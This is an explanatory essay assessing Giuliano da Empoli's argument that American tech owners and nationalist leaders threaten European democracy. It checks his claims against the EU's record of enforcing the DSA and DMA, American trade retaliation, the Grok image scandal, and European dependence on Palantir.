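# Giuliano da Empoli on Europe's response to tech oligarchs and AI

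## Who is Giuliano da Empoli, and what does he think Europe is facing?

Giuliano da Empoli (born 1973) is an Italian-Swiss writer and former political adviser who writes in French. He is best known for *The Wizard of the Kremlin* (2022), a novel about Vladimir Putin's court, and *The Hour of the Predator* (2025), a short book of scenes from recent political life. He argues that the owners and heads of the largest American technology companies, whom he calls tech oligarchs, have joined nationalist leaders in an attack on liberal democracy, and that Europe's governments have mostly failed to see it. He calls both groups "predators", meaning people who gain power by acting fast and ignoring rules.

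Da Empoli grew up close to politics. His father, Antonio, advised the Italian prime minister Bettino Craxi on economics and was wounded by Red Brigades gunmen in 1986. Giuliano studied law in Rome and political science in Paris, according to his biography from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French research group. Nordiske Mediedager's conference biography, *Giuliano da Empoli*, lists him as deputy mayor for culture in Florence from 2009 to 2012 and adviser to Prime Minister Matteo Renzi from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 he founded Volta, a think tank in Milan.

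His job with Renzi was mostly to observe, and he wrote no speeches. In *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin (2/2)* (Gastineau, 2026), Renzi's former spokesman Filippo Sensi says da Empoli liked to be the third person in the room, who sits silently through a meeting and notices what the minister cannot. He ran for the Italian Senate in Tuscany in 2018 and lost, then settled in Paris the following year.

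Da Empoli became famous in France with his novel *Le Mage du Kremlin* (*The Wizard of the Kremlin*), which Gallimard published just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. In it, a retired Kremlin adviser, Vadim Baranov, tells a visitor about his career. Da Empoli modelled Baranov on Vladislav Surkov, Putin's strategist. The book has sold 930,000 copies, according to Gastineau (2026) in *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin (1/2)*, and a film version reached cinemas in January 2026. *L'Heure des prédateurs*, the French original of *The Hour of the Predator*, has sold 366,000 copies in France. A new novel, *Le Fondateur*, came out there in the autumn of 2026. Tonkin (2026), in *Giuliano da Empoli*, notes that its hero resembles the investor Peter Thiel.

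Politicians read da Empoli, and some of them know him well. Emmanuel Macron presented him with the Légion d'honneur in November 2025. *The Hour of the Predator* opens inside the 2024 UN General Assembly, but da Empoli never explains why he was there. *Europe's New Court Intellectual* (2026), published in the American journal Liberties, reports that he had come with Macron and is scathing about his closeness to politicians. This access lets him describe scenes that few writers could have witnessed, but it also means he has friends among the people whose failures he describes. He does not claim to be neutral about Europe. In Prospect's *Meet the 21st century's apex predators* (2025), he calls himself a "convinced European" and, more recently, a "sort of a European federalist, which I wasn't before".

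### His role at Le Grand Continent

Da Empoli also works with Le Grand Continent, a Paris-based review of geopolitics published in several languages. Accounts of his position there conflict. *L'AI è una grande partita di potere* (Peduzzi, 2026), an interview in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, introduces him as the review's "direttore", but in it he describes himself as "a kind of old uncle" to a staff aged between 25 and 35.

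Gilles Gressani directs the review. Gressani (2023) dates his tenure from 2019 in his curriculum vitae, and Normandie pour la Paix's *Gilles Gressani*, a speaker's biography for a peace forum, also gives him the title of director. Da Empoli instead directs the series of collective volumes that the review publishes in print with Gallimard. He edited *Fractures de la guerre étendue* (2023), *Portrait d'un monde cassé* (2024) and *L'empire de l'ombre* (2025), and a press article reposted on futurology.today credits him with the 2026 volume on China as well. French title pages use "sous la direction de" for the editor of such a book, which is probably where the Italian label comes from.

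The 2025 volume is fairly typical of his approach. It includes a manifesto by Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who wants to replace democracy with something like rule by a chief executive, and texts by the investor Marc Andreessen and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It also includes an essay by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, on Silicon Valley's "permanent coup d'état". Da Empoli told Prospect that calling an adversary bad or mad satisfies one's own side but achieves little, and that it is more useful to "try to get into their logic".

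### The argument of "The unholy alliance"

His most compact account of that logic appeared in the Financial Times on 27 September 2025. *The unholy alliance* (da Empoli, 2025) starts from a speech Elon Musk gave two weeks earlier to "Unite the Kingdom", a London rally organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Musk told the crowd that "violence is coming" and called for the dissolution of Parliament. Da Empoli thinks the speech was perfectly intelligible, though British ministers found it baffling and offensive, and that it is a huge mistake to put it down to one billionaire's eccentricity.

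Da Empoli says business elites used to rely on moderate politicians of left and right, more or less interchangeable, who ran their countries by liberal democratic principles and market rules. He calls this the Davos consensus, after the annual meeting in Switzerland. In his account, technology owners went along with it because they did not yet feel strong enough to do otherwise. His example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who helped Barack Obama's 2012 campaign target voters in key states and stayed largely behind the scenes. Musk gave Donald Trump similar help in 2024, but did so publicly. Da Empoli sees Trump's victory that year as the turning point, because the owners could now fight the old elites openly.

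Schmidt's work for Obama is documented, and it shows that technology companies' involvement in elections did not begin on the right. But da Empoli offers no measure to support his judgement that Schmidt's help counted for as much as Musk's. He goes further in the book, claiming in a passage quoted by Liberties that the American antitrust authority dropped its legal action against Google two weeks after Obama's re-election. These details are wrong. The Federal Trade Commission closed an investigation in January 2013, eight weeks after the vote, and had never brought an antitrust suit against Google.

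Da Empoli also describes "rituals of degradation" under the old arrangement. In his account, an oligarch steps off his private jet, annoyed at having to spend time on a politician he sees as a tribal chief. The politician receives him with the honours of a state visit, begs for a research centre or an AI laboratory, and settles for a selfie. Da Empoli says he lost count of such meetings as an adviser. His eyewitness account is a composite, with no country, date or name. A 2023 panel in Lisbon, where he appeared with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before senior politicians and officials, is easier to identify. Asked in The Irish Times' *Giuliano da Empoli on 'predatory' big tech and Trump* (2025) why the old leaders had been so passive, he answered that people at the centre of a system do not see what is coming from the fringes.

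Da Empoli attributes the technology owners' alliance with nationalists partly to temperament. Both groups, he writes, consist of eccentrics who broke rules to get ahead, distrust experts and despise bureaucrats. One could find exceptions to this description, but his argument rests mainly on the groups' shared interests. He calls their convergence "structural" because both draw their power from the upheaval that digital media brought about, and neither will put up with limits on what it wants. He grants that several technology owners still think of themselves as progressives, but on his account their private sympathies make no difference, so pointing to a liberal billionaire does not refute him. A large company that accepted a substantial limit on its power over a long period would be better evidence against him.

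Da Empoli borrows his explanation from military history. When defensive techniques improve faster than offensive ones, aggression becomes expensive and wars grow rare, but when attackers gain the advantage, wars multiply. He argues that the internet clearly favors attackers, because a disinformation campaign costs nothing while defending against it is "almost impossible". Political competition used to take place in public squares, newspapers and broadcasting, where each country's laws and customs set the limits. Now that it has moved online, the only rules left are those of the platforms. He calls the result a "digital Somalia", a failed state the size of the planet, ruled by digital warlords.

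He gives no figures for any of this, and "nothing" is plainly an exaggeration. The asymmetry is easy to believe, since a false story takes minutes to write and far longer to disprove. But the ease of attack alone does not explain why the nationalists should be the ones to benefit. His explanation also depends on the ranking systems that decide what users see. He said in The Irish Times that "the formula is rage plus the algorithm", and that without the algorithmic boost "we'd be looking at something quite different". So how easy it is to attack depends partly on how companies design their products, and a law could change those designs. His diagnosis leaves room for a remedy only on this reading, since there would be little point in asking governments to act if defence were impossible whatever they did.

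Da Empoli also argues that many voters have concluded that the system is stuck and that it makes no difference whom they elect. The predators offer them what he calls a political miracle, in which the leader suspends the laws of the state, as God suspends the laws of nature, and gets a visible result. Nayib Bukele's government in El Salvador has put 80,000 people in prison without trial, and da Empoli accepts that the murder rate there has really fallen. Liberals respond by talking about rules and procedure, which he thinks is correct but politically feeble. He treats the line "let's kill all the lawyers" from Shakespeare's *Henry VI* as the predators' common programme.

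The Democrats may well be the more lawyerly party, but one piece of da Empoli's evidence exaggerates the contrast with Republicans. Citing the columnist Janan Ganesh, he writes that Tim Walz was the first candidate on a Democratic presidential ticket since 1980 without a law degree, whereas none of the four Republican presidents in that time had a legal background. But Al Gore, an earlier Democratic candidate, left law school without a degree. The comparison also includes every Democratic candidate but only those Republicans who became president, which leaves out Bob Dole, Mitt Romney, Mike Pence and JD Vance, all of whom have or had law degrees.

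Da Empoli warns that today's democracies could go the way of "the tiny Italian republics of the early 16th century", the world in which Machiavelli wrote *The Prince*. He finds precedents for Trump in Tacitus and Suetonius. In the book he likens Western politicians to the Aztecs, who bowed to the conquistadors' thunder in the hope of sharing their magic. He is open about relying on analogy. *Giuliano Da Empoli e l'Intelligenza Autoritaria* (Demichelis, 2025) quotes a passage in which he says that he writes as an Aztec scribe would, through images more than concepts. His analogies convey how quickly an order can collapse when its rulers misjudge a newcomer, but they cannot show that today's order will collapse. The Italian republics were small and faced the armies of much larger kingdoms, while the EU has some 450 million inhabitants and a market that American companies badly want. Da Empoli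 himself complains that Europe has powers and leaves them unused, a problem the Italian republics hardly had.

Da Empoli discusses Europe only late in the essay, in one paragraph. He writes that the technocrats who run the EU's institutions and most of its member states prefer to pretend that Trump's challenge comes down to "the negotiation of a few technical agreements". Two months before the essay, the European Commission had accepted a 15% American tariff on most EU exports and presented the deal as a way to restore stability. Da Empoli thinks the Commission misunderstood the challenge, because the goal of Trump and the technology owners is "to impose regime change on this side of the Atlantic as well".

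With that sentence he moves from what people have done to what they intend, and the evidence becomes uneven. It is strongest for Musk, who has backed the Alternative for Germany and wanted the British Parliament dissolved. The essay contains little proof of the American government's intentions, but some appeared ten weeks later, when the White House published a National Security Strategy whose aims included cultivating resistance within European nations to the continent's current course. The evidence on the other owners is thinner. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in January 2025 that he would work with Trump against foreign governments that push American companies to censor more, and he complained about European laws in particular. But a company can want to get rid of a law without wanting to get rid of the government that passed it. Da Empoli would reply that this distinction no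 longer holds once a company's power depends on there being no limits at all, but that repeats his structural argument and adds no evidence about anyone's plans.

Da Empoli concedes that the populists and the technology owners have different futures in mind, and recalls the awkwardness when Musk began to enthuse about robots out of *Star Trek* at Robinson's rally. The populists look back to a premodern kind of authority, while the technology owners look ahead to a "post-human" world. They also quarrel over policy, and his example is the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreigners. Technology companies depend on it, but much of Trump's movement wants it gone. Eight days before the essay appeared, Trump had imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications. Da Empoli writes that "countless" other issues divide them, though he doesn't mention that Musk and Trump had fallen out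 in public that June over a budget bill. He thinks a common enemy and a common method hold the alliance together. Such an alliance can do a great deal of damage while it lasts, but its members have little reason to stay together once the enemy is beaten.

### The European laws at issue

The European rules these companies most resent are already largely in force, and da Empoli told Peduzzi that his first request is simply that Europe apply them.

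The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and how transparent they must be about their decisions. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The DSA is the law most relevant to da Empoli's argument that attack is cheap, because it covers the design of platforms' ranking systems.

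The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with economic power by limiting how the largest platforms, which the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", may treat competitors and business users. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above a rival's in search results. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them, and the makers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

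## What does he want Europe to do with the laws it already has?

In a conversation at a festival in Venice, which Il Foglio published on 15 June 2026, Peduzzi asked da Empoli how Europe could build its own space for freedom and democracy in the little time it has. He said there were a couple of fairly simple things to do, and the simplest was to apply the laws Europe already had. He said it was failing to do so because it was afraid.

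Da Empoli also thinks Europeans are wrong to call these laws "regulations". He accepts that the term is technically right, since the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act are all regulations in EU law, meaning that they apply directly in every member state. But he thinks the word makes a law sound like a bureaucracy that oppresses people. He says the bureaucracy that businesses complain about is rarely European, and that their trouble nearly always comes from dealing with 27 national systems. He could have added that an EU regulation often replaces many sets of national rules with one. Germany, for example, repealed most of its own law on illegal posts in 2024 because the DSA covered the same ground.

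Da Empoli explains Europe's timidity by borrowing a description of Trump from the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin. Yarvin says Trump walks into a room and behaves as if he had every power, and the people there may then behave as if he did. Da Empoli says this has worked many times. Europe, he says, tends to walk in and "not exercise even the powers we have". He is referring to areas where the EU has real authority of its own, and he names trade and digital matters.

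The comparison makes sense as a point about deterrence. A company decides how carefully to follow a law partly by guessing what will happen if it doesn't, so a regulator's powers gradually stop deterring companies if it never uses them. The comparison works less well as advice, because Trump's method depends on ignoring legal limits, and the Commission tends to lose in court when it ignores them. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had infringed the company's rights of defence. So when the Commission moves slowly, it may be afraid, or it may be protecting a decision against appeal. Da Empoli discussed no particular case with Peduzzi, and we can't tell which explanation is right without looking at the cases.

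### From investigation to fine

The Commission supervises the largest platforms directly and mostly leaves the smaller ones to national regulators. It usually begins by asking a company for information, and if it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings. It may then issue preliminary findings, which tell the company what the Commission thinks it has done wrong. The company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. Only then can the Commission issue a non-compliance decision and a fine. The fine depends on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, up to the DSA's limit of 6% of turnover. A company that still doesn't comply risks periodic penalties, and one that disagrees can challenge the decision in the General Court.

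Some cases end without a fine because the company offers commitments that the Commission makes legally binding. TikTok settled a case about its advertising this way in December 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Meta did the same a year later in a case about its tools for reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

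The DSA sets no deadline for closing a case. On 3 December 2026, the day Euronews reported Meta's commitments, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in a separate case about scam advertisements, more than two and a half years after opening it in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of these advertisements, with billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports.

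### The fines so far

Between April 2025 and July 2026 the Commission fined six companies under the DSA and the DMA, for a total of €2.46 billion.

| Company | Law | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | DMA | March 2024 | June 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million |
| Meta | DMA | March 2024 | July 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million |
| X | DSA | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025 | €120 million |
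| Temu | DSA | October 2024 | July 2025 | May 2026 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | DSA | March 2024 | June 2025 | July 2026 | €550 million |
| Google | DMA | March 2024 | March 2025 | July 2026 | €890 million |

The fines on Apple and Meta, which totalled €700 million, were the first under the DMA, according to Belga's *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching EU digital rules*. Apple had stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made users either pay or accept personalised advertising. After the decision, it agreed to offer them a version that uses less of their data, as the European Commission (2025) announced that December. Google was fined for using its search engine and app store to push consumers towards its own services, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*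 (2026).

Both Chinese marketplaces had failed to deal properly with illegal products. The Commission based most of its case against Temu on the company's poor assessment of the risk, according to *The Commission takes the lead* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. In AliExpress's case, the Commission also found that the company had done too little to reduce the risk (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

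Taken literally, da Empoli's claim is wrong. Four of these fines came before he spoke in Venice, and the two largest followed within six weeks. American companies account for about 70% of the total, and the Commission fined Google after months of American warnings, so it has not simply targeted companies whose government it doesn't fear.

He has a stronger case about the severity of the Commission's penalties. Eunews (2026) points out that AliExpress's fine was under 1% of the €120 billion turnover of its parent company, Alibaba, when the legal limit is 6%. Google's fine was about 0.25% of Alphabet's revenue, under a law that allows 10%, and Apple's and Meta's fines were even smaller shares of their revenue. X may be the exception, since press estimates put its revenue below $3 billion a year, which would make its fine roughly 5% of revenue. But companies also have to change their products,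 which can cost them more than the fine. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that the DMA forces the company "to strip away real-time search features".

The dates in the table allow a rough test of whether fear delayed the Commission's decisions. The Commission has done most of its investigating by the time it issues preliminary findings, so a long wait after that is more suspicious than a long investigation. Apple, Meta and Temu waited about 10 months for their decisions, and AliExpress waited 13. Google waited 16 months and X nearly 17, and both waits ran through the 2025 tariff negotiations with Trump. That fits da Empoli's explanation, though six cases are too few to prove it. The X decision was also the first non-compliance decision under the DSA, so the Commission had an ordinary reason to be careful.

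Some evidence of political caution is more direct. Il Foglio reported that the Commission had reduced the fines on Apple and Meta to avoid tension with Washington. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a fine on Google's advertising business, under older competition law, after the trade commissioner reportedly objected, but it imposed the fine of €2.95 billion within days. However, one case the Commission dropped is evidence against da Empoli's view. When it fined Apple in April 2025, it also closed an investigation into how iPhone users choose a browser, because Apple had changed the design.

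In November 2025 the Commission also proposed loosening some of Europe's rules. Its "digital omnibus" would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses and relax parts of EU data-protection law, but leave the main duties of the DSA and the DMA alone. Da Empoli complains that Europe has powers it doesn't use. Postponing a law has much the same effect as not enforcing it, and attracts less attention than dropping a case against a famous company.

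### X, Grok and the ranking of posts

The X case matters most to his argument because Musk is his leading example of a tech oligarch. The Commission opened the case on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*) and fined X for three breaches. X misled users by the way it sold its blue checkmark, which had once meant that X had verified who an account belonged to. It also kept an unreliable archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*) and gave researchers too little access to its data.

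Musk called for the abolition of the EU the next day, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X*. But his company later submitted a plan for complying on advertising and data access, which the Commission approved in July 2026 (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Even the most hostile of the owners did some of what a European regulator told him to do while he fought the fine in court.

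Before the Commission fined X, many people expected it to let the company off. Valentina Golunova, a researcher on digital democracy, says in Maastricht University's *Can Europe resist the digital oligarchy?* that Europe has the legal tools but Trump's intimidation has left it without the political will to use them. She cites the hesitation over X as evidence, but the fine has since weakened that evidence.

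The checkmark and the archive are side issues for da Empoli, who worries about how ranking systems spread rage. The Commission has been much slower to act on that problem. Its investigation of X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts a user sees, also dates from December 2023, but two years later the Commission had reached no decision. In January 2026 it widened the investigation and, on the same day, opened a new case about Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

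In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, and they produced and spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found no assessment of Grok in any of the three annual risk reports X had filed. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had still not decided the case in early December 2026. Vergnolle notes that nobody seriously disputes that such images are illegal, so if the Commission can't enforce the law here, it will hardly manage to do so with disinformation. She also doubts the value of a new EU ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect that week, when Europe could vigorously enforce the rules it has. Da Empoli also puts enforcing existing laws ahead of passing new ones.

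Ten months is not long for a DSA case, however, so the lack of a decision on Grok is little evidence of fear so far. The Commission has also started to challenge ranking systems on other platforms. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings about features of Instagram and Facebook that keep people scrolling, including their "highly personalised recommender systems" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). In November it told TikTok to change its main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

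Those cases are about users' health, especially children's. None of the six fines concerns a platform's influence on an election or public debate, which is the danger da Empoli describes. Europe isn't always ahead even in protecting children. By August 2026 Meta had accepted sweeping limits on teenagers' use of its platforms in some American states, while the Commission was still waiting for an offer (The Local, 2026).

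### The threat of American retaliation

The main objection to stricter enforcement is that it would hurt Europe's trade. American threats became specific soon after the X fine, when the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, warned in December 2025 of fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that he named the delivery group DHL, the software company SAP and the AI company Mistral, among others. A week later the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA's creation, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

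The pressure grew in 2026. On 24 July, the day after the Google fine, Trump promised an immediate trade investigation under Section 301, a law that lets a president answer unfair trade practices with tariffs. He predicted a "substantial" tariff and said the EU would have to reverse its penalties (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). In September the Justice Department applied to support X's appeal at the General Court. The department complained that the Commission was trying to "control American engines of innovation and economic growth" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

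Washington's case includes arguments as well as threats. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues that the EU set the DMA's thresholds to catch mostly American firms. Most of the gatekeepers are American, though ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, is also one. The Commission answers that the rules are the same for everyone and that the companies they catch are simply the biggest. Both claims can be true, because a legislator who sets a size threshold for digital platforms knows roughly which companies it will cover.

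Da Empoli did not discuss tariffs with Peduzzi, but his *Financial Times* essay implies that giving up a fine or a law would not make Europe safe if Trump and the technology owners want regime change there. The American tariffs of 2026 give this some support. In July, Trump's government announced tariffs on more than 60 countries, saying they did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. In November it proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, and Greer's office cited excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The Commission could not have resolved either complaint by treating Google more leniently.

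Canada's experience comes closer to showing what yielding brings than the EU's does, because the EU never fully yielded. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a digital services tax that Trump had attacked, in order to restart trade talks. A month later he raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. The concession didn't protect Canada from the increase, although Trump gave other reasons for it and might have taken harsher measures if Canada had kept the tax.

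Enforcement still carries risks. A government that wants to punish the EU for a fine can choose another legal ground, and exporters who had nothing to do with the case would pay. European governments also depended on American weapons and intelligence to help Ukraine, which made caution in 2025 more reasonable than da Empoli's word "fear" suggests. He does see one advantage in the quarrel. He told Peduzzi that the American bloc is now so openly hostile that Europeans have to try very hard not to notice it.

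### The free-speech objection

American officials also object to the DSA on principle, calling it censorship. ANSA (2025) reported that Zuckerberg made the same objection in January 2025 when he asked Trump to defend American companies against EU penalties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, responds in Euronews' *EU presses on with digital laws despite opposition from the US* (2025) that the laws protect free expression and that "we are not regulating the content at all."

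The X fine fits her description, since none of the three breaches involved leaving up a post that X should have deleted. But the description is too broad as a general statement, because platforms have to act when someone notifies them of illegal content, and the largest must reduce risks to elections and civic debate. Other EU and national laws define what is illegal, but a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover may delete lawful posts to be safe, without any official asking it to. The DSA's defenders can point out that platforms must also give reasons when they remove something and let the user appeal. Meta's commitments of December 2026 gave its users more ways to challenge such decisions, so in that case enforcement helped people whose posts the company had taken down.

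Da Empoli's reasons make the charge harder to answer, because he wants Europe to apply its laws as a defence against a political bloc. A critic could say that this is how a neutral law becomes a weapon against opponents. He would do best to keep to the ranking algorithms. If the Commission makes a company change how its feed ranks posts, everyone can still publish what they like, though some will reach fewer people.

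## What does he want Europe to do about AI and its dependence on American technology?

In Venice, da Empoli gave Europe two tasks. The easy one was to apply its existing laws, and the other was to develop an attractive model of its own. He said much less about the second task, but his view of AI explains why he thinks Europe needs its own model.

He told Peduzzi that opposing AI would be as stupid as opposing electricity. He thinks Europeans are wrong to treat AI as a matter of business and innovation when it is mainly "a great contest for power". He wants to know who holds that power, within what limits, with what responsibilities, and whether they respect people's rights. He had made the same case to the Spanish magazine Agenda Pública in January 2026, adding that whoever controls AI will influence how people perceive reality.

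The politicians in da Empoli's *Financial Times* essay who beg an oligarch for a laboratory treat AI as an industry and want more of it. A government that sees AI as a source of power will also ask what happens if the owner withdraws the service. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denies cutting off its services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

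Da Empoli thinks AI strengthens companies against states. In *The Hour of the Predator*, he writes that AI is in the hands of companies "that have elevated themselves to the ranks of nation states", a line that Liberties quotes with approval. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, makes a similar point in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (Bradford, 2026). But some companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computers can then run the model without the maker's permission. A ministry that does so depends much less on the company that trained the model, though it still needs chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia.

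His book also treats Kafka's *The Trial* and *The Castle* as the novels that anticipated AI, according to Opexnews' *« L'heure des prédateurs » de Giuliano da Empoli*. In both, a man faces an authority that never explains its decisions. The comparison suits chatbots less than it suits software that judges job applicants or benefit claims. The Commission wants to postpone the AI Act's duties for such high-risk uses.

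Da Empoli thinks societies can influence what AI does to them, and he cites printing as an example. He says movable type was basically one technology but had completely different effects in imperial China, Reformation Europe and the Muslim caliphates. However, part of the difference came from the writing system. Chinese printers had movable type by about 1040, four centuries before Gutenberg, but their script has thousands of characters, which made carved wooden blocks more practical for most books. The Ottoman Empire fits his argument better, since Istanbul had no Muslim-run press until the 1720s, though historians disagree about how much the sultans' policy contributed to this.

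The history of printing in Europe supports da Empoli's claim that a technology's effects depend on the society that receives it, but he needs better evidence that a government can choose those effects. Popes and kings tried hard to control printing and often failed, because printers in Amsterdam could publish what Paris had banned.

### What he takes from China

Da Empoli points to China, whose leaders, he says, realised some years ago that digital technology was a contest for power, when founders such as Jack Ma of the online retailer Alibaba were becoming increasingly prominent. Ma disappeared for four months, and the Communist Party brought the country's technology companies largely under its control. It did so to preserve its power, despite Western warnings that China would stop innovating and fall behind. Da Empoli thinks Europe should have "a similar capacity".

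He rejects the party's methods and the values it was defending, but he admires its readiness to take an economic risk to protect a political model. In Europe's case, that model is liberal democracy and certain rights.

Ma was in fact out of sight for a little under three months. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within days they stopped the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have raised at least $34 billion, and he didn't reappear until January 2021. That April the authorities fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position, then restricted ride-hailing, video games and private tutoring. The big Chinese internet companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Alibaba's shares fell by over three-quarters in two years, partly because of pandemic lockdowns and a property slump.

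The crackdown was expensive, but China has not fallen far behind in AI. In late 2026 Chinese companies make the best models with public weights, and they trail the leading American laboratories by some months. Alibaba is one of the strongest.

Chinese AI may have done well in spite of the crackdown, which mostly hit consumer businesses while the state kept putting money into chips and AI. DeepSeek, the laboratory whose cheap model alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund, not one of the platforms the party had disciplined. But da Empoli's argument only requires that a government can restrain its technology owners without ruining the industry, and China is decent evidence for that.

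Da Empoli made a stronger claim to Agenda Pública, saying that China's protection of its political system "also boosted its tech sector". He was talking there about independence from American technology, which is a different policy from disciplining Ma. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google closed its mainland search engine a year later. This left Chinese companies with a huge market largely to themselves, which probably did help them. Da Empoli said Europe would need to do "something similar" and would get there only through a digital trade conflict with the United States. He did not say which American services, if any, Europe should shut out.

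Beijing could discipline Ma because he, his companies and most of his customers were in China. The owners who worry da Empoli live in the United States, whose government defends them. The EU can fine them and, in extreme cases, restrict their services, but Europeans rely on those services every day. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, so their computers store much of Europe's data and run much of its software. Da Empoli admits he is not a technology expert. He says the European experts he talks to acknowledge the dependence but think Europe has the engineers and entrepreneurs to cope with a break.

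China also interests him because its thinkers ask different questions about AI. Americans, he told Peduzzi, imagine a race in which whoever builds superintelligence "reaches God". The Chinese writers he has read ask what would happen if everyone lost their jobs at once. He connects their caution with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialisation, in which tens of millions died. He says this is only his own understanding of them, and that China is still investing aggressively.

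### The warning about Palantir

Da Empoli's clearest example of dependence is Palantir, an American company co-founded by Peter Thiel that helps governments, police forces and businesses analyse large amounts of data. In an interview in Montreal on 26 November 2026, he warned that governments that rely on private companies to organise and analyse sensitive information risk losing control of some of their most important functions, including military operations, border control and intelligence. He said these companies hold an immense power that reaches "the very heart" of state sovereignty (Glorieux, 2026, *L'auteur européen Giuliano da Empoli explore la quête de pouvoir*).

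France, one of Europe's most capable states, shows how hard it can be to stop relying on an American supplier. Its domestic intelligence service turned to Palantir as an emergency measure after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, and a decade later France was still trying to replace the company. On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that a French company, ChapsVision, would take over the work. Palantir replied that its contract, which the service had renewed in December for several years, "remains fully in force". Haski (2026), in *La Francia prova a fare a meno della Palantir*, thinks both sides were right but that neither told the whole story.

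Poland, by contrast, has signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million for Palantir's military AI, Maven Smart System (Belfiore, 2026, *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir*). The Polish government promises to keep control of its data, but nobody can yet verify this. During a visit to Warsaw, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called European officials in charge of innovation "half-idiots or cowards" (Belfiore, 2026, *Demi idiots*).

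In its "Sovereignty Manifesto", summarised in InternetUA's *Palantir кидає виклик Європі новим маніфестом ШІ* (2026), Palantir argues that a state can fully control its own data and models without losing effectiveness. It has built a platform with Nvidia that runs open models on isolated government systems. This reasonably answers the fear that secrets will leak to America, but it doesn't address da Empoli's main worry, because an army can own all its data and still be unable to plan an operation without Palantir's software. A better test is how quickly a government could switch to another supplier, and France's experience suggests that switching is slow.

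Still, European governments have reasons to accept the risk. Oren (2026), in *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*, describes a choice between proven military software and less dependence on foreigners. Poland borders Russian territory and is poorly placed to wait years for a European equivalent. Even the EU's defence commissioner called Palantir "a great company" in September, according to Euronews' *Palantir est une entreprise formidable* (2026). Da Empoli identifies a real danger, but in Montreal he gave no advice to a government that considers a weaker army a greater danger.

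### "L'Empire de l'ombre"

Da Empoli wrote the introduction to *L'Empire de l'ombre* ("The Empire of Shadow"), his volume on war and AI for Le Grand Continent, which came out in spring 2025. It was the review's fourth print volume, according to Le Grand Continent's *Avant-première de l'Empire de l'ombre* (2025). Other people wrote the rest of the texts, so the proposals in them are not necessarily his.

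In his signed summary of the book, da Empoli argues that the new elites in Washington and Silicon Valley present their project as inevitable, but attack Europe so fiercely that they must see it as an obstacle. He concludes that Europeans have more power than they imagine and should begin by refusing to submit. The inference is shaky because people also attack targets they think are weak, as larger kingdoms did with the Italian republics he cites as a warning.

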